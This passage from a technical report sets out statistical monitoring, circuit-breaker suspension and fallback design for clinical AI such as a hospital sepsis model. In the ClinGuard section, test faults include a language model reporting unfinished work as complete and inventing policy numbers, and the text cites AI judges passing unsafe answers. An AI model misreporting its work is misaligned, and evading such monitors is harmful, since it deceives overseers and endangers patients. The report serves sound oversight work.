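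The Bonferroni threshold stays the same however many charts are moving. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of reported charts that are false alarms, and it lowers the threshold when several charts show evidence together. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) adapts this method to continuous monitoring. In the paper's simulation of 100 data streams over 400 time steps, with the expected share of false alarms limited to 5%, a stream moving alone needed a likelihood ratio of 800,000 to be reported. When ten streams moved together, each needed only 80,000.

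On the CUSUM's logarithmic scale, the threshold falls from 13.6 to 11.3, which brings detection forward by about a day and a half for charts the size of the Boston one. This suits a hospital where one broken laboratory feed affects ten wards at once. If the operator only needs to know whether something has changed, not which wards are affected, adding the wards' CUSUMs together can be even faster.

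*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods of this kind for running many monitors of a clinical AI at once. It is a position paper, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran their simulations on artificial data, so neither work shows how the methods perform on hospital alert counts.

### Persistence rules and two levels of alarm

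A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the flag rate stays beyond a limit for several checks. Suppose the Boston hospitals set the limits at two sigma and required the rate to be beyond the same limit two days in a row. If the days were independent, a false alarm would occur about once every 2.7 years, compared with once a year for a three-sigma chart. Either method would take about eight days on average to detect a rise to 17%. For a rise to 21.4%, the average would be two days with the persistence rule and one with the three-sigma chart. The persistence rule would never raise an alarm for a spike lasting a single day.

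Much of that advantage disappears if consecutive days are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, one unusual day is often followed by another, and the two-day rule would give about three false alarms a year. Operators who want a persistence rule should either count only newly flagged patients, which removes most of the correlation, or set the limit by replaying their own data.

An operator can also set two thresholds, a lower one that notifies staff and a higher one that trips the circuit breaker. Suspending the system by mistake is worse than investigating needlessly, so the higher threshold should produce false alarms much less often. If the hospitals accept one false notification a year and one false trip in ten years, the limits on a daily p-chart are 3.0 and 3.64 sigma. The monitor would then notify staff when the flag rate exceeds 19.1% and suspend the system when it exceeds 20.2%.

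| New flag rate | Average time to notification | Average time to trip |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8 days | About 20 days |
| 21.4% | 1 day | 1 to 2 days |

After a modest shift, people thus have nearly two weeks to investigate before the system suspends itself, while a severe shift triggers suspension almost at once. The lower limits, 8.9% and 7.8%, work the same way when the recommendation rate falls.

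Errors in the baseline affect the false alarm rate more when the threshold is high. After four weeks of data, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 14%. If the true value is 14% higher than the estimate, false notifications rise from one a year to about three, and false trips rise from one every ten years to one every two years. An operator should therefore collect more baseline data before switching on automatic suspension than before switching on notifications alone.

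### Why a fixed cutoff for the stability index fails

Many monitoring tools come with default thresholds that ignore all of this. The population stability index, for example, usually comes with a fixed cutoff between 0.1 and 0.25. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested the 0.2 cutoff on 30 simulated days without drift. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, which were census records with 14 features used to predict income. Singh calculated the index with ten bins and averaged the results over five repetitions.

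The false alarms follow largely from the size of the batches. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, explain that with B bins, n recent records and m baseline records, the index under no drift is approximately a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). Its expected value is therefore

**(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)**

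With a large baseline, random sampling alone gives an average index of roughly (B − 1)/n, which is 9/50 = 0.18 at 50 records a day, just below the cutoff. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 days would have an alarm according to the chi-square formula if the 14 features were independent and any one of them could set it off.

| Records a day | Expected index with no drift | Days with a false alarm | Days predicted |
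|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29 | 7 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 | Less than 1 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 | Less than 1 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0 | Less than 1 |

The formula explains the constant alarms at 50 records, but not the many alarms at 100 and 150. Sparse bins are a likely reason for those, because some census features have rare values and the index becomes very large when a bin is nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise at least five expected records in every bin and at least 400 records in the smaller sample.

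Their check of the formula needs a correction. The mean index in 10,000 simulations was 0.0183, close to the stated prediction of 0.0180. But the formula gives 0.036 for the two samples of 500 they report, whereas 0.0180 fits two samples of 1,000.

An operator can use the chi-square distribution to set a cutoff that suits the hospital's patient volume. With ten bins, a large baseline and daily checks, a cutoff of about 25/n gives one false alarm a year, where n is the number of patients a day. That is 0.5 for a unit with 50 patients a day, 0.06 for the Boston hospitals with 415, and 0.006 for a health system with 4,150. The usual 0.2 is too low for the unit and far too high for the other two. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also criticizes fixed cutoffs in credit scoring, because the right value falls as the sample grows and rises with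 the number of groups. In a very large system, a cutoff of 0.006 would pick up shifts too small to matter clinically, so the operator should also set a minimum size of change worth investigating.

Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At 200 records a day, it gave false alarms on an average of 0.2 days out of 30, and it detected drift on 90% of days when Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The stability index detected drift on 84% of those days. Maximum mean discrepancy, with its default settings, detected none of the age shifts.

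The paper reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables show identical results with and without the correction for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at every batch size. It also gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. Fourteen uncorrected tests at 5% should produce a false alarm on about half of all days, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases. The study therefore provides no evidence of the correction's effect.

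### Thresholds that do not transfer between populations

A threshold that adapts to the local baseline can still fail. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested three CUSUM thresholds on synthetic patients across 16 diseases, with three cohorts per disease, for a total of 48 runs. The monitor tracked the gap in error rates between patients with public or no insurance and those with commercial insurance, rather than a flag rate, so it required known outcomes. Each run had 40 checks of 1,200 patients, and the researchers introduced a fault at the 20th check. They set each threshold as a multiple of the standard deviation in that run's first eight checks.

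| Threshold | Faults detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 41 of 48 | About 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 checks |
| 6 sigma | 40 of 48 | About 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 checks |
| 8 sigma | 38 of 48 | About 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 checks |

The averages hide large differences between cohorts. At six sigma, all 27 false alarms came from five runs that shared one random seed (the number that determines a simulated cohort). The other 43 runs had none, so an average run length of 21 checks describes hardly any of the runs. Seven of the eight missed faults came from a different seed. That seed's baselines were noisier, which raised the adaptive threshold in the runs where the fault was hardest to see.

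Roy and colleagues therefore recommend no default threshold. They advise choosing a target false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating the threshold on stable data from the hospital's own patients, and recalibrating it when the population changes. Their evidence for the difference between cohorts comes from only three seeds. With eight baseline checks, the standard deviation is also uncertain by about 27%, so a longer baseline might have reduced the problem. But their advice is consistent with the arithmetic for p-charts, where a small error in the standard deviation changes the false-alarm rate severalfold.

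### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. A longer average run length only postpones the false alarm. An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability of ever raising one, however often someone checks the result.

Such a test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, and each new observation multiplies the stake by a factor that averages no more than 1 if the claim is true. If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. An ordinary test run daily at P < 0.05 would give about 18 false alarms a year.

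*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, March 2026) introduced PITMonitor, which applies this idea to calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. For each prediction, the monitor records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution, for example at its 30th percentile, and ranks that value among all the earlier ones. As long as calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy can win on average. After a change, some ranks become more common, and the monitor learns to bet on them.

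Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each of which changed after 2,500 observations, and compared it with detectors from a standard software library at their default settings. PITMonitor gave a false alarm on 3.8% of the streams, within its 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others.

| Type of change | PITMonitor's mean delay | ADWIN's mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all the data | 77 observations | 27 |
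| Gradual, affecting all the data | 189 | 27 |
| Local at first, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window, was faster every time and gave false alarms on only 0.9% of the streams. However, it has no guarantee for longer monitoring, and the Boston hospitals would produce 2,500 stable observations in only six days. Four of the other detectors gave false alarms on more than 90% of the streams, which is another reason not to rely on default thresholds.

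PITMonitor can't monitor recommendation rates, because it needs the outcome of every prediction. A sepsis model's outcomes arrive late, and treatment changes them. The monitor also raises an alarm if calibration improves. It detects changes more slowly after a long stable period, because its betting strategy has adapted to the old data and the new observations soon become part of the comparison group.

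The betting method doesn't require outcomes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a version that could use the same data on flagged and unflagged patients as a CUSUM. It spreads the initial stake over all possible start dates for a change, with less on later dates, so detecting a later change takes more evidence. If the Boston hospitals allowed one possible start date per day and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, detecting a rise to 17% after a year of stable operation would take up to about ten days, compared with four for the CUSUM.

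That could be an acceptable tradeoff for a threshold that suspends the system, since a false suspension is disruptive and should be rare. The CUSUM is more useful for notifying staff, who can tolerate one false alarm a year. The guarantee also covers only chance variation around a known, constant rate. If the flag rate rises every winter, the test will eventually raise an alarm because of that seasonal rise.

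### Replaying past data

All these calculations assume more regular data than hospitals produce, so an operator should test the complete monitor before relying on it. The operator should first replay at least a year of past scores in order, giving the monitor only the data that would have been available on each day. The replay includes the weekends, seasonal changes and repeated inpatients that the formulas leave out. The operator should set the threshold on one part of the record and count false alarms on another, because a threshold tuned and tested on the same months will look better than it is.

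Staff should investigate each alarm in the replay before calling it false, because old data can contain faults that nobody noticed. A single year without false alarms is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low, since a monitor that averaged three a year would still have none in about 5% of years. Resampling whole weeks from several years gives a steadier estimate, provided that the operator replaces each week with one from the same season.

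The second test replays known incidents, which requires a dated record of them. Mayo's error log for Control Tower is a good example. Its entries from 2019 to 2023 include model errors after an Epic software upgrade in April 2021, a change to a store of diagnosis codes that broke a query in November 2022, and an unintended code change that altered the data format in April 2023. The team compiled the log from emails, so it contains only problems that someone noticed and wrote about.

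The results should list every incident separately. Ray and colleagues tested six methods on four faulty alerts, and no single method found the faults in all four. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarises this test by saying that all six methods could identify known malfunctions. A hospital that read only that summary might choose one method and expect it to catch everything.

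### Injecting faults

Few hospitals have enough recorded incidents, so the operator also needs to add artificial ones to real data. Changing the inputs and running the model again is better than simply multiplying the alert counts. Deleting all lactate results, for instance, shows how the model responds to a failed laboratory feed, which may be a fall in the flag rate, a rise or no change at all. The test set should include at least these faults:

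- a spike that lasts one day
- a complete silence, both across the hospital and on a single unit
- a lasting step, such as a rise from 14% to 17%
- a slow drift of half a percentage point a month
- opposite changes in two units that leave the total unchanged.

The operator should start each test fault on many different dates, including weekends and holidays, because the delay before an alarm depends on the day and on the chart's running total when the fault begins. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the delay was longest when the change came at the start of monitoring, because the running total was then zero. A monitor that staff have just reset after a repair also starts from zero.

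The results should list missed faults separately, because a stricter threshold can look faster than it is if the average delay includes only the faults it detected. Roy and colleagues give this warning about their own table.

### Running silently and reporting the results

After the replay, the monitor should run on live data for a few months without alerting the staff on call. This reveals problems that don't show up in stored data, such as late results or records that the system corrects afterwards. Three months is too short to confirm a rate of one false alarm a year, but long enough to check the limits. If the baseline is correct, about four days in 90 should fall outside two sigma. If 12 do, the limits are too narrow.

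The final report should give the number of false alarms per year and the number of patients exposed to each type of fault before the alarm. The table shows an example for the Boston hospitals, using delays calculated from the formulas instead of test results. Together, the four detectors would raise about four false alarms a year.

| Fault and detector | Average delay | Eligible patients before the alarm | Effect |
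|---|---|---|---|
| No flags at all; alarm after four hours of silence | 4 hours | About 70 | 10 flags missing, one or two of them for patients with sepsis |
| Rise to 21.4%; p-chart | Just over 1 day | About 480 | 35 extra patients flagged |
| Rise to 17%; CUSUM | 4 days | About 1,700 | 50 extra patients flagged |
| Drift of half a point a month; EWMA | 3.5 months | About 44,000 | 390 extra patients flagged |

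Counting the patients affected makes it easier for clinicians to judge whether a threshold is acceptable. Four hours without alerts may do more harm than months of slow drift that produces extra flags, because a patient with sepsis may wait longer for antibiotics if there is no alert, while most of the extra flags take some of a nurse's time.

The delay should also include the time until a person sees the alarm. Mayo's analysts checked their monitor on Mondays and Thursdays, so a fault that began just after Thursday's check could go unseen for four days, and the average wait was 1.8 days. If the system at the Boston hospitals stopped issuing flags entirely, that average wait would increase the number of missed flags from 10 to about 100. An alarm that detects such a stop is of little use unless it reaches someone on duty or triggers a response automatically.

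## Designing automatic suspension

Automatic suspension can follow the design of a software circuit breaker, which stops a program from repeatedly calling a service that has failed. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a guide for programmers, describes a component between the program and the service, with three states named after those of an electrical breaker. While closed, the breaker lets requests through and counts recent failures. If the failures exceed a threshold within a given period, the breaker opens, blocks requests and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a test, closing if they succeed and reopening if they fail.

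For a clinical AI, the corresponding states are running, suspended and limited trial. In a limited trial, the system might show alerts on one ward while staff watch the flag rate there.

A hospital can't copy the software design exactly. A failed request returns an error, but a faulty sepsis model produces alerts that look like any others, so the breaker has to detect the fault from rates and inputs. Restarting on a timer is also risky. A timer suits an overloaded server, which often recovers within minutes, but in Boston it would have restarted the rule with the outdated drug code still in it. A clinical system should stay suspended until somebody has found the cause or the data show that a known temporary fault has ended.

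### Trip conditions

Some faults are obvious enough for the breaker to detect without statistics, such as when scores stop arriving, a required input is missing for most patients, or scores come from an unapproved model version. Fixed limits work well for these faults because they act at once and show staff what is wrong. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance leaves predefined limits.

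For drift, the breaker can use the two-level statistical limits described earlier. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and temporary suspension when safety is threatened.

Floods of alerts and silence need separate rules because suspension has a different effect in each case. During a flood, suspension removes the unwanted alerts. When the system has gone silent, there are no alerts to remove, so suspension is useful only for notifying clinicians that the alerts have stopped and for starting the fallback. If the flag rate has fallen but not to zero, the remaining alerts may still be correct, so it is better to leave them on and start the fallback alongside them.

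A breaker that uses only the flag rate would have tripped at many hospitals in spring 2020, whether or not the extra sepsis alerts were correct. A breaker that also checks the model's inputs can choose between actions. If the flag rate and the share of missing laboratory results rise together, it suspends the alerts. If the flag rate rises but the inputs look normal, it can take a milder step and let people decide whether to suspend the alerts. Waiting for proof of a fault before acting would be a poor solution, since even correct alerts can overwhelm staff.

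### One unit, one site or everywhere

*Circuit breaker design pattern*, an encyclopedia article, cites Marc Brooker's warning that a breaker can mistake a partial failure for a total one and bring down a whole system. The same could happen in a hospital group. Suppose the three Boston-area hospitals are equally large and a coding error at one of them raises its flag rate from 14% to 35%. The combined rate would rise to 21%, above the 20.2% limit, so the breaker would trip and the two hospitals whose alerts were working correctly would lose them too.

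A breaker can also suspend too little. A new model version affects every site, but chance makes the rise look larger at some than at others. If the breaker suspended only the site with the highest rate, the same fault would continue at the others.

One solution is to check the other two hospitals before deciding which to suspend. Together they have about 277 hospitalisations a day, so their combined rate should stay below 18.2% (two sigma) on nearly all normal days. If it does, the breaker suspends only the third hospital; otherwise it suspends all three.

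The same reasoning applies to units within a hospital, but the counts are smaller, so fixed limits work better. If a ward's vital signs stop arriving, the breaker can act on that ward without estimating a flag rate from 20 patients.

### From a notice to a full stop

Suspension is only one of several possible actions, and the right one depends on where the fault probably lies.

| Action | What clinicians see | When it fits | Main weakness |
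|---|---|---|---|
| Notify operators | The usual alerts | A modest shift, perhaps from case mix | Nothing changes until someone acts |
| Stop interrupting | A quiet mark in the patient list | Many alerts of doubtful value | Clinicians may overlook correct ones |
| Limit the rate | Some of the alerts | A flood that staff can't keep up with | Correct alerts disappear too |
| Return to an earlier version | Alerts from the old model | A fault in a new version | The old model reads the same data feeds |
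| Shadow mode | A notice instead of alerts | A severe, unexplained shift | All correct alerts disappear |
| Full stop | A notice instead of alerts | Software that disrupts other systems | No new scores to help find the cause |

A rate limit can discard correct alerts along with false ones. If specificity fell to 80%, the Boston hospitals would have about 89 flagged patients a day, and eight or nine of them would have sepsis. A cap of 58 alerts a day, first come, first served, would restore the normal workload but drop about three of the correct flags. Showing the highest scores first would help only if the fault had not changed how patients were ranked.

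Returning to an earlier version of the model helps if an update caused the shift, but not if a laboratory code was renamed, because the old version would misread the code too. The hospital also has to keep the old version installed, with its own threshold and baseline.

Shadow mode is usually the best form of suspension because the system keeps producing scores, which operators can use to find the fault and check the repair. Stopping the software completely is better if running it is harmful, as with the malfunctioning alerts in the 2018 collection that slowed down the record system, or if the AI can place orders without a clinician.

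### The fallback and the message

A fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If vital signs stop reaching the sepsis model, a simpler rule computed from the same feed will fail too, and nurses will have to screen patients at the bedside. Usual care may also have changed since the AI was introduced. If a ward dropped routine sepsis screening because the model seemed to make it unnecessary, the hospital has to reintroduce that screening before relying on it as a fallback.

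Fertility clinics need manual procedures because some of their decisions depend on exact timing. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* notes that an outage of a cloud-based system forces clinics back to manual protocols, and recommends writing them down in advance.

Some systems have a fallback built into the software. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, used recent step counts to decide whether to send a suggestion, and substituted estimates when the counts arrived late. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that the real counts later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could not reconstruct why the app had made its decisions. A hospital should therefore record when a fallback was active and what data it used.

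Clinicians need to know when the system is suspended, or they may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. A notice should replace the last score so that nobody acts on an old value. It might read: "Sepsis alerts have been off in this hospital since 10:15. No alert does not mean low risk. Screen every patient by hand with each set of vital signs." If a flood of alerts triggered the suspension, staff also need a list of the patients whom the system flagged shortly before it, since some may be receiving antibiotics because of a false alert.

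An AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria, may act as a safeguard by blocking an unsafe draft or sending an urgent case to a clinician. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) suggests charting how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases, with a CUSUM that prompts a review when it crosses its threshold. But the paper warns that disabling such a judge may remove that safeguard, so the hospital should verify the fallback before release.

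A breaker on the judge therefore also has to control the system that the judge checks. If the judge checks AI-written discharge instructions, suspending only the judge lets unchecked instructions reach patients. The breaker should send the instructions to a clinician or also suspend the system that writes them. Leaving a faulty judge on is also unsafe. In one evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges given a pass-or-fail prompt passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

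### Latching and rapid switching

A latching breaker stays open until a person resets it. Without a latch, it can switch on and off repeatedly when the flag rate settles near the limit. If the true rate at the Boston hospitals were 20%, the daily rate would exceed the 20.2% limit by chance on about 46% of days, and the alerts would switch on or off roughly every other day. Clinicians could hardly know from one shift to the next whether the alerts were on for their patients.

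Setting a lower threshold for switching the system back on than for switching it off reduces this problem, as does requiring several normal days in a row. Switching to shadow mode makes either rule easier to apply, because the breaker can still measure the flag rate while the alerts are hidden.

The most detailed test of such rules comes from outside medicine. In November 2026, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, described a framework that responds to drift by retraining the model, raising an alarm to operators (the "alert" of the title) or returning to the previous version. It retrains only if three gates are open:

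1. A detector has signalled drift.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have known outcomes.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, five percentage points by default.

If the detector signals but either of the other gates is closed, the framework raises an alarm and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, until 300 of them have known outcomes, and then all cases for another 600. Software engineers call this staged release a canary. The framework goes back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data become corrupted.

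Sadeghian and colleagues compared the framework with simpler policies on 13 data streams, which included electricity, airline, weather and insect-sensor data but no clinical data. The framework did not perform best overall. When retraining required few resources, one of two simple policies, retraining on a schedule or retraining at every drift signal, had the best or joint-best result on every stream. Removing the canary, which also made rollback impossible, improved the framework's result on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with subtle data corruption, where rollback should have been most useful, the framework did worse than both simple retraining policies in all 30 runs.

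These results show that extra safety steps have drawbacks even in a simulation where nobody depends on the predictions, but they don't show that staged release is a mistake in a hospital. The scoring gave every correct prediction the same value, so a harmful error counted no more than a trivial one. The canary also rejected many new models that would have been improvements, which matters less when a hospital wants to stop a faulty version than when it wants to adapt quickly.

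The rules for leaving a suspension are more useful to a hospital. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the framework blocks retraining until 200 consecutive records are clean or 5,000 records have passed. After a rollback caused by poor accuracy, it waits for 1,500 records but can resume sooner in an emergency. Sadeghian and colleagues compared these cause-dependent holds with a single pause of 5,000 records. Their planned test found no meaningful difference, because the faults did not coincide with the pause as intended. They then built a stream in which corrupted data cleared up 500 records before a real change. In all 30 runs, the single pause was still blocking retraining when the change came, while the cause-dependent hold had ended. Accuracy was 67% with the cause-dependent hold and 62% with the single pause.

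They designed that stream to produce the problem, so the gain is little evidence of how often the problem occurs. The principle still suits a clinical breaker. A suspension caused by a missing data feed can end automatically once the feed has been complete for a while, but one caused by an unexplained rise in the flag rate should stay latched. The breaker should also latch if the same fault returns soon after an automatic restart.

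### ClinGuard

Few designs for clinical AI combine monitoring with automatic restriction, and some of them have not been implemented. For example, Stummer (2026) proposes a drift monitor and a circuit breaker in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* but has implemented neither. ClinGuard, which a team mainly at Duke University described in October 2026, has been bench-tested.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies it to care coordination rather than diagnosis or treatment. Its worked example is transferring a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. A language model drafts the referral and proposes each step. A separate program, the sentinel, checks each proposal against fixed rules, then approves it, returns it for revision, vetoes it or passes it to a person.

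ClinGuard sets one of three levels of autonomy for each type of task, version of the procedure and hospital unit. At level 0 the system runs in shadow mode, at level 1 a person must approve every action, and at level 2 it may carry out defined low-risk administrative tasks by itself. The circuit breaker lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people. A separate kill switch shuts down a whole procedure.

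Two kinds of signal can lower the system's autonomy level. The monitor evaluates single events, such as a failed delivery, an overdue reply or a cluster of vetoes, as they arrive and aims to respond within seconds. It evaluates input drift, differences between patient groups and signs of alert fatigue over a rolling window, normally seven days. Only the event signals can also stop an action already under way.

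For the windowed signals, the design calls for a CUSUM that compares current behaviour with a baseline from the unit's own period in shadow mode. Staff have to set a new baseline when the procedure, the rules or the language model changes. One of the charted quantities is the entropy of the sentinel's verdicts,

**H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ**

where pᵥ is the share of proposals that receive verdict v. Entropy is low when one verdict dominates. A lasting change from the baseline suggests that the language model or the sentinel is behaving differently. But 90% approvals and 90% vetoes can give exactly the same entropy, so the number by itself doesn't reveal which has become common. ClinGuard has an additional alarm for an approval rate of 100% without a recent change of rules. Charting the share of each verdict separately would be simpler and would catch more.

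Wu and colleagues tested the sentinel by inserting faults into proposals based on synthetic patients and on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They counted a fault as intercepted only if the right check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original.

| Inserted fault | Synthetic patients | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Required document missing | 56.5% | 37% |
| Invented policy number | 99% | 100% |
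| Step taken too early | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated patient data | 100% | 100% |
| Unfinished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The figures for missing documents are low because the original proposals in the test data already lacked a required screening form, so the check fired on them too. The researchers derived the faults from the sentinel's own rules, so the high figures confirm that the rules run but don't show how many natural errors they would catch. In a separate load test, the sentinel approved none of 674 proposals, partly because of missing forms, so the results can't show how well it recognises a proposal that is ready to go ahead.

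The kill switch took 0.131 milliseconds to act, and the breaker that responds to a high rate of vetoes took 0.472 milliseconds after its condition was met. These times are negligible compared with the hours or days a monitor takes to detect most shifts. However, they were measured on one workstation and don't include the time needed to change what clinicians see in a commercial record system.

Nobody has yet used the automatic downgrades live, and the paper gives no detection delay or false-alarm rate for the CUSUM. A randomised trial in Duke's hospitals is still being planned. Units would start in shadow mode and then move to level 1, where a person approves every action that leaves the hospital.

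### Overrides, monitor failures and vendors

It should be easier to suspend a system than to restart it. A senior clinician on any shift should be able to stop the alerts without proving a fault, since people often notice problems that don't show up in a count. Operators may also need to prevent an automatic suspension, for example when they know that an epidemic has raised the flag rate. That override should expire after a day or two in case someone forgets to remove it.

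The monitor can also fail. ClinGuard fails closed, meaning it authorises no action if it can't check the rules or write to its log. This is sensible for software that sends referrals by itself, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital then depends on the supervisor being available. For sepsis alerts, failing closed would shut off a working warning system because of a fault in the monitor. It is better to leave the alerts on, notify the operators and have someone count the flags by hand until the monitor works again.

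Somebody also has to notice if the monitor stops. The monitor can send a regular signal to a second, very simple program that raises an alarm when the signal is late. The monitor and the AI should run on separate machines. In the pilot study of MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, the algorithm and the main server program ran on the same machine without being isolated from each other. Ghosh and colleagues report that memory problems eventually crashed both.

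Automatic suspension requires a way for the hospital to turn the tool off. Wu and colleagues point out that vendors of record systems generally let outside software read data but tightly restrict what it can change. A hospital's monitor might therefore be able to read every sepsis score but not hide an alert. The hospital can ask for its own off switch in the contract, or pass the vendor's scores through a local program that decides whether to display them. If it has to call the vendor instead, the contract should set a maximum response time that also applies at night.

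### A trip specification for the sepsis model

The following specification is for the second version of the Epic model at the three Boston-area hospitals. It assumes that live use has confirmed the shadow-mode baseline of 58 newly flagged patients a day among 415 hospitalisations. The daily flag rate is the number of newly flagged patients divided by the number of hospitalisations that began that day.

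| Condition | Checked | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of eligible patients have had no new score for 30 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Show the outage notice and start manual screening on the affected units |
| No newly flagged patient for 5 hours | Every 15 minutes | Show the notice and start manual screening at all three hospitals |
| At least 40 newly flagged patients in 4 hours | Every 15 minutes | Shadow mode and manual screening |
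| Daily flag rate above 20.2% | Daily | Shadow mode and manual screening |
| Daily flag rate below 7.8% | Daily | Keep the alerts and add manual screening |
| Unapproved model version or threshold | At each scoring run | Return to the approved version, or shadow mode if that is impossible |

Operators receive an alarm with every trip. They also receive an alarm, without a trip, after four hours of silence, when the daily rate falls outside 8.9% to 19.1%, or when the CUSUM detects a smaller lasting shift.

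The five-hour limit for silence would trip falsely about once every eight years if flags arrived evenly around the clock. If nights are much quieter, the hospitals need a longer limit for those hours. The limit for missing scores also applies during planned maintenance, because patients are just as unprotected then as during a fault.

The flood limit of 40 newly flagged patients in four hours is about four times the average of ten. Even at times of day twice as busy as average, chance would produce 40 in only about one four-hour period in 40,000. The system would reach the limit only if it flagged patients at a rate equal to about 58% of hospitalisations. The flood limit is therefore meant for gross faults, and the daily limit has to catch smaller rises.

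For a flood or a high daily rate, the breaker suspends alerts at one hospital alone only if the other two have a normal combined rate. Trips caused by missing scores end automatically after six hours of complete data, unless a second one occurs within a week. All other trips stay latched until the operators and a senior physician agree to begin a limited trial. The senior physician on duty can suspend the alerts at any time. If the monitor sends no signal for an hour, the operators receive an alarm and the alerts stay on.

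Suppose a laboratory begins sending results in the wrong unit at 9:00, and the error adds 25 flagged patients an hour across all three hospitals. By 10:15 the four-hour count has passed 40, and the breaker hides the alerts everywhere, after about 31 patients have received a false alert. The staff receive a list of everyone flagged since 6:15, because the suspension indicates only that the fault probably began within the past four hours. With the daily limit alone, the alerts would have continued until midnight and the error would have added about 375 flagged patients.

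### Drills

A hospital can test these arrangements by deliberately switching the system off. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend verifying a fallback in advance but don't describe how, and published accounts of such drills for clinical AI are hard to find.

A cautious drill might last two hours on a few wards. The operators trip the breaker to put the system into shadow mode, and the ward staff follow the notice as they would in a real suspension. A clinician who isn't taking part watches the hidden scores and calls the ward if the manual screening misses a patient who needs attention. The operators record how long it takes for the last alert to disappear, for the notice to appear on every screen and for the first manual screening to begin.

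The drill can't show whether the fallback detects sepsis as well as the model. In two hours, the model flags only about five patients across all three Boston hospitals, and usually at most one of them has sepsis. If the fallback is a simple rule, the operator can apply it to last year's records and compare its sensitivity with the model's 62%. Manual screening is harder to evaluate because past records show what nurses found while the alerts were on, not what they would have found without the alerts.

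Other drills can test the rest of the design. The operators can stop the monitor without warning and see who notices, or send many artificial patients through a test copy of the record system. The basic drill is worth repeating after major software upgrades, a common cause of malfunctions. At least one drill should take place at night. If the vendor controls the switch and takes three hours to answer the phone, checking the flag rate every 15 minutes will do little to protect patients.

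## Weighing false suspensions against late ones

Suspending a working sepsis model has the same effect on patients as a silent failure. At the three Boston-area hospitals, eight or nine patients with sepsis would go without an alert each day, and some of them would wait longer for antibiotics. Nurses would have to screen by hand, and operators would spend hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Clinicians might also take the alerts less seriously after seeing them disappear for no reason.

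A late suspension leaves a faulty system running. Some patients miss treatment because their alerts don't appear, and others receive tests and antibiotics they don't need. If the model's specificity fell to 80%, each day of delay would add about 31 false alerts. Staff would see about ten alerts for every true case instead of seven, and might begin to ignore true alerts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an alarm has sounded and the operator must decide whether to suspend the system while staff investigate. Let p be the probability that the alarm reflects a harmful fault. B is the benefit lost per day by suspending a sound system, and H is the net harm per day of leaving a faulty one running. Both are measured against the fallback. On average, suspending costs (1 − p)B a day and leaving the system on costs pH. Suspension is the better choice when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which rearranges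 to

**p > B/(B + H)**

If H equals B, suspension is justified only when the alarm is more likely to be real than false. If H is nine times B, a 10% probability that the alarm is real is enough. If the faulty model is still better than the fallback, H is negative, and suspending the model harms patients even when the fault is certain. This can happen when a fault adds false alerts but the model still flags most patients with sepsis.

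Suspension also has a one-off cost, C, for the disruption of changing over to the fallback and back. If the system is faulty, the hospital will pay C sooner or later anyway, so C counts only against a false suspension. If the investigation takes T days, the condition becomes

**p > (B + C/T)/(B + C/T + H)**

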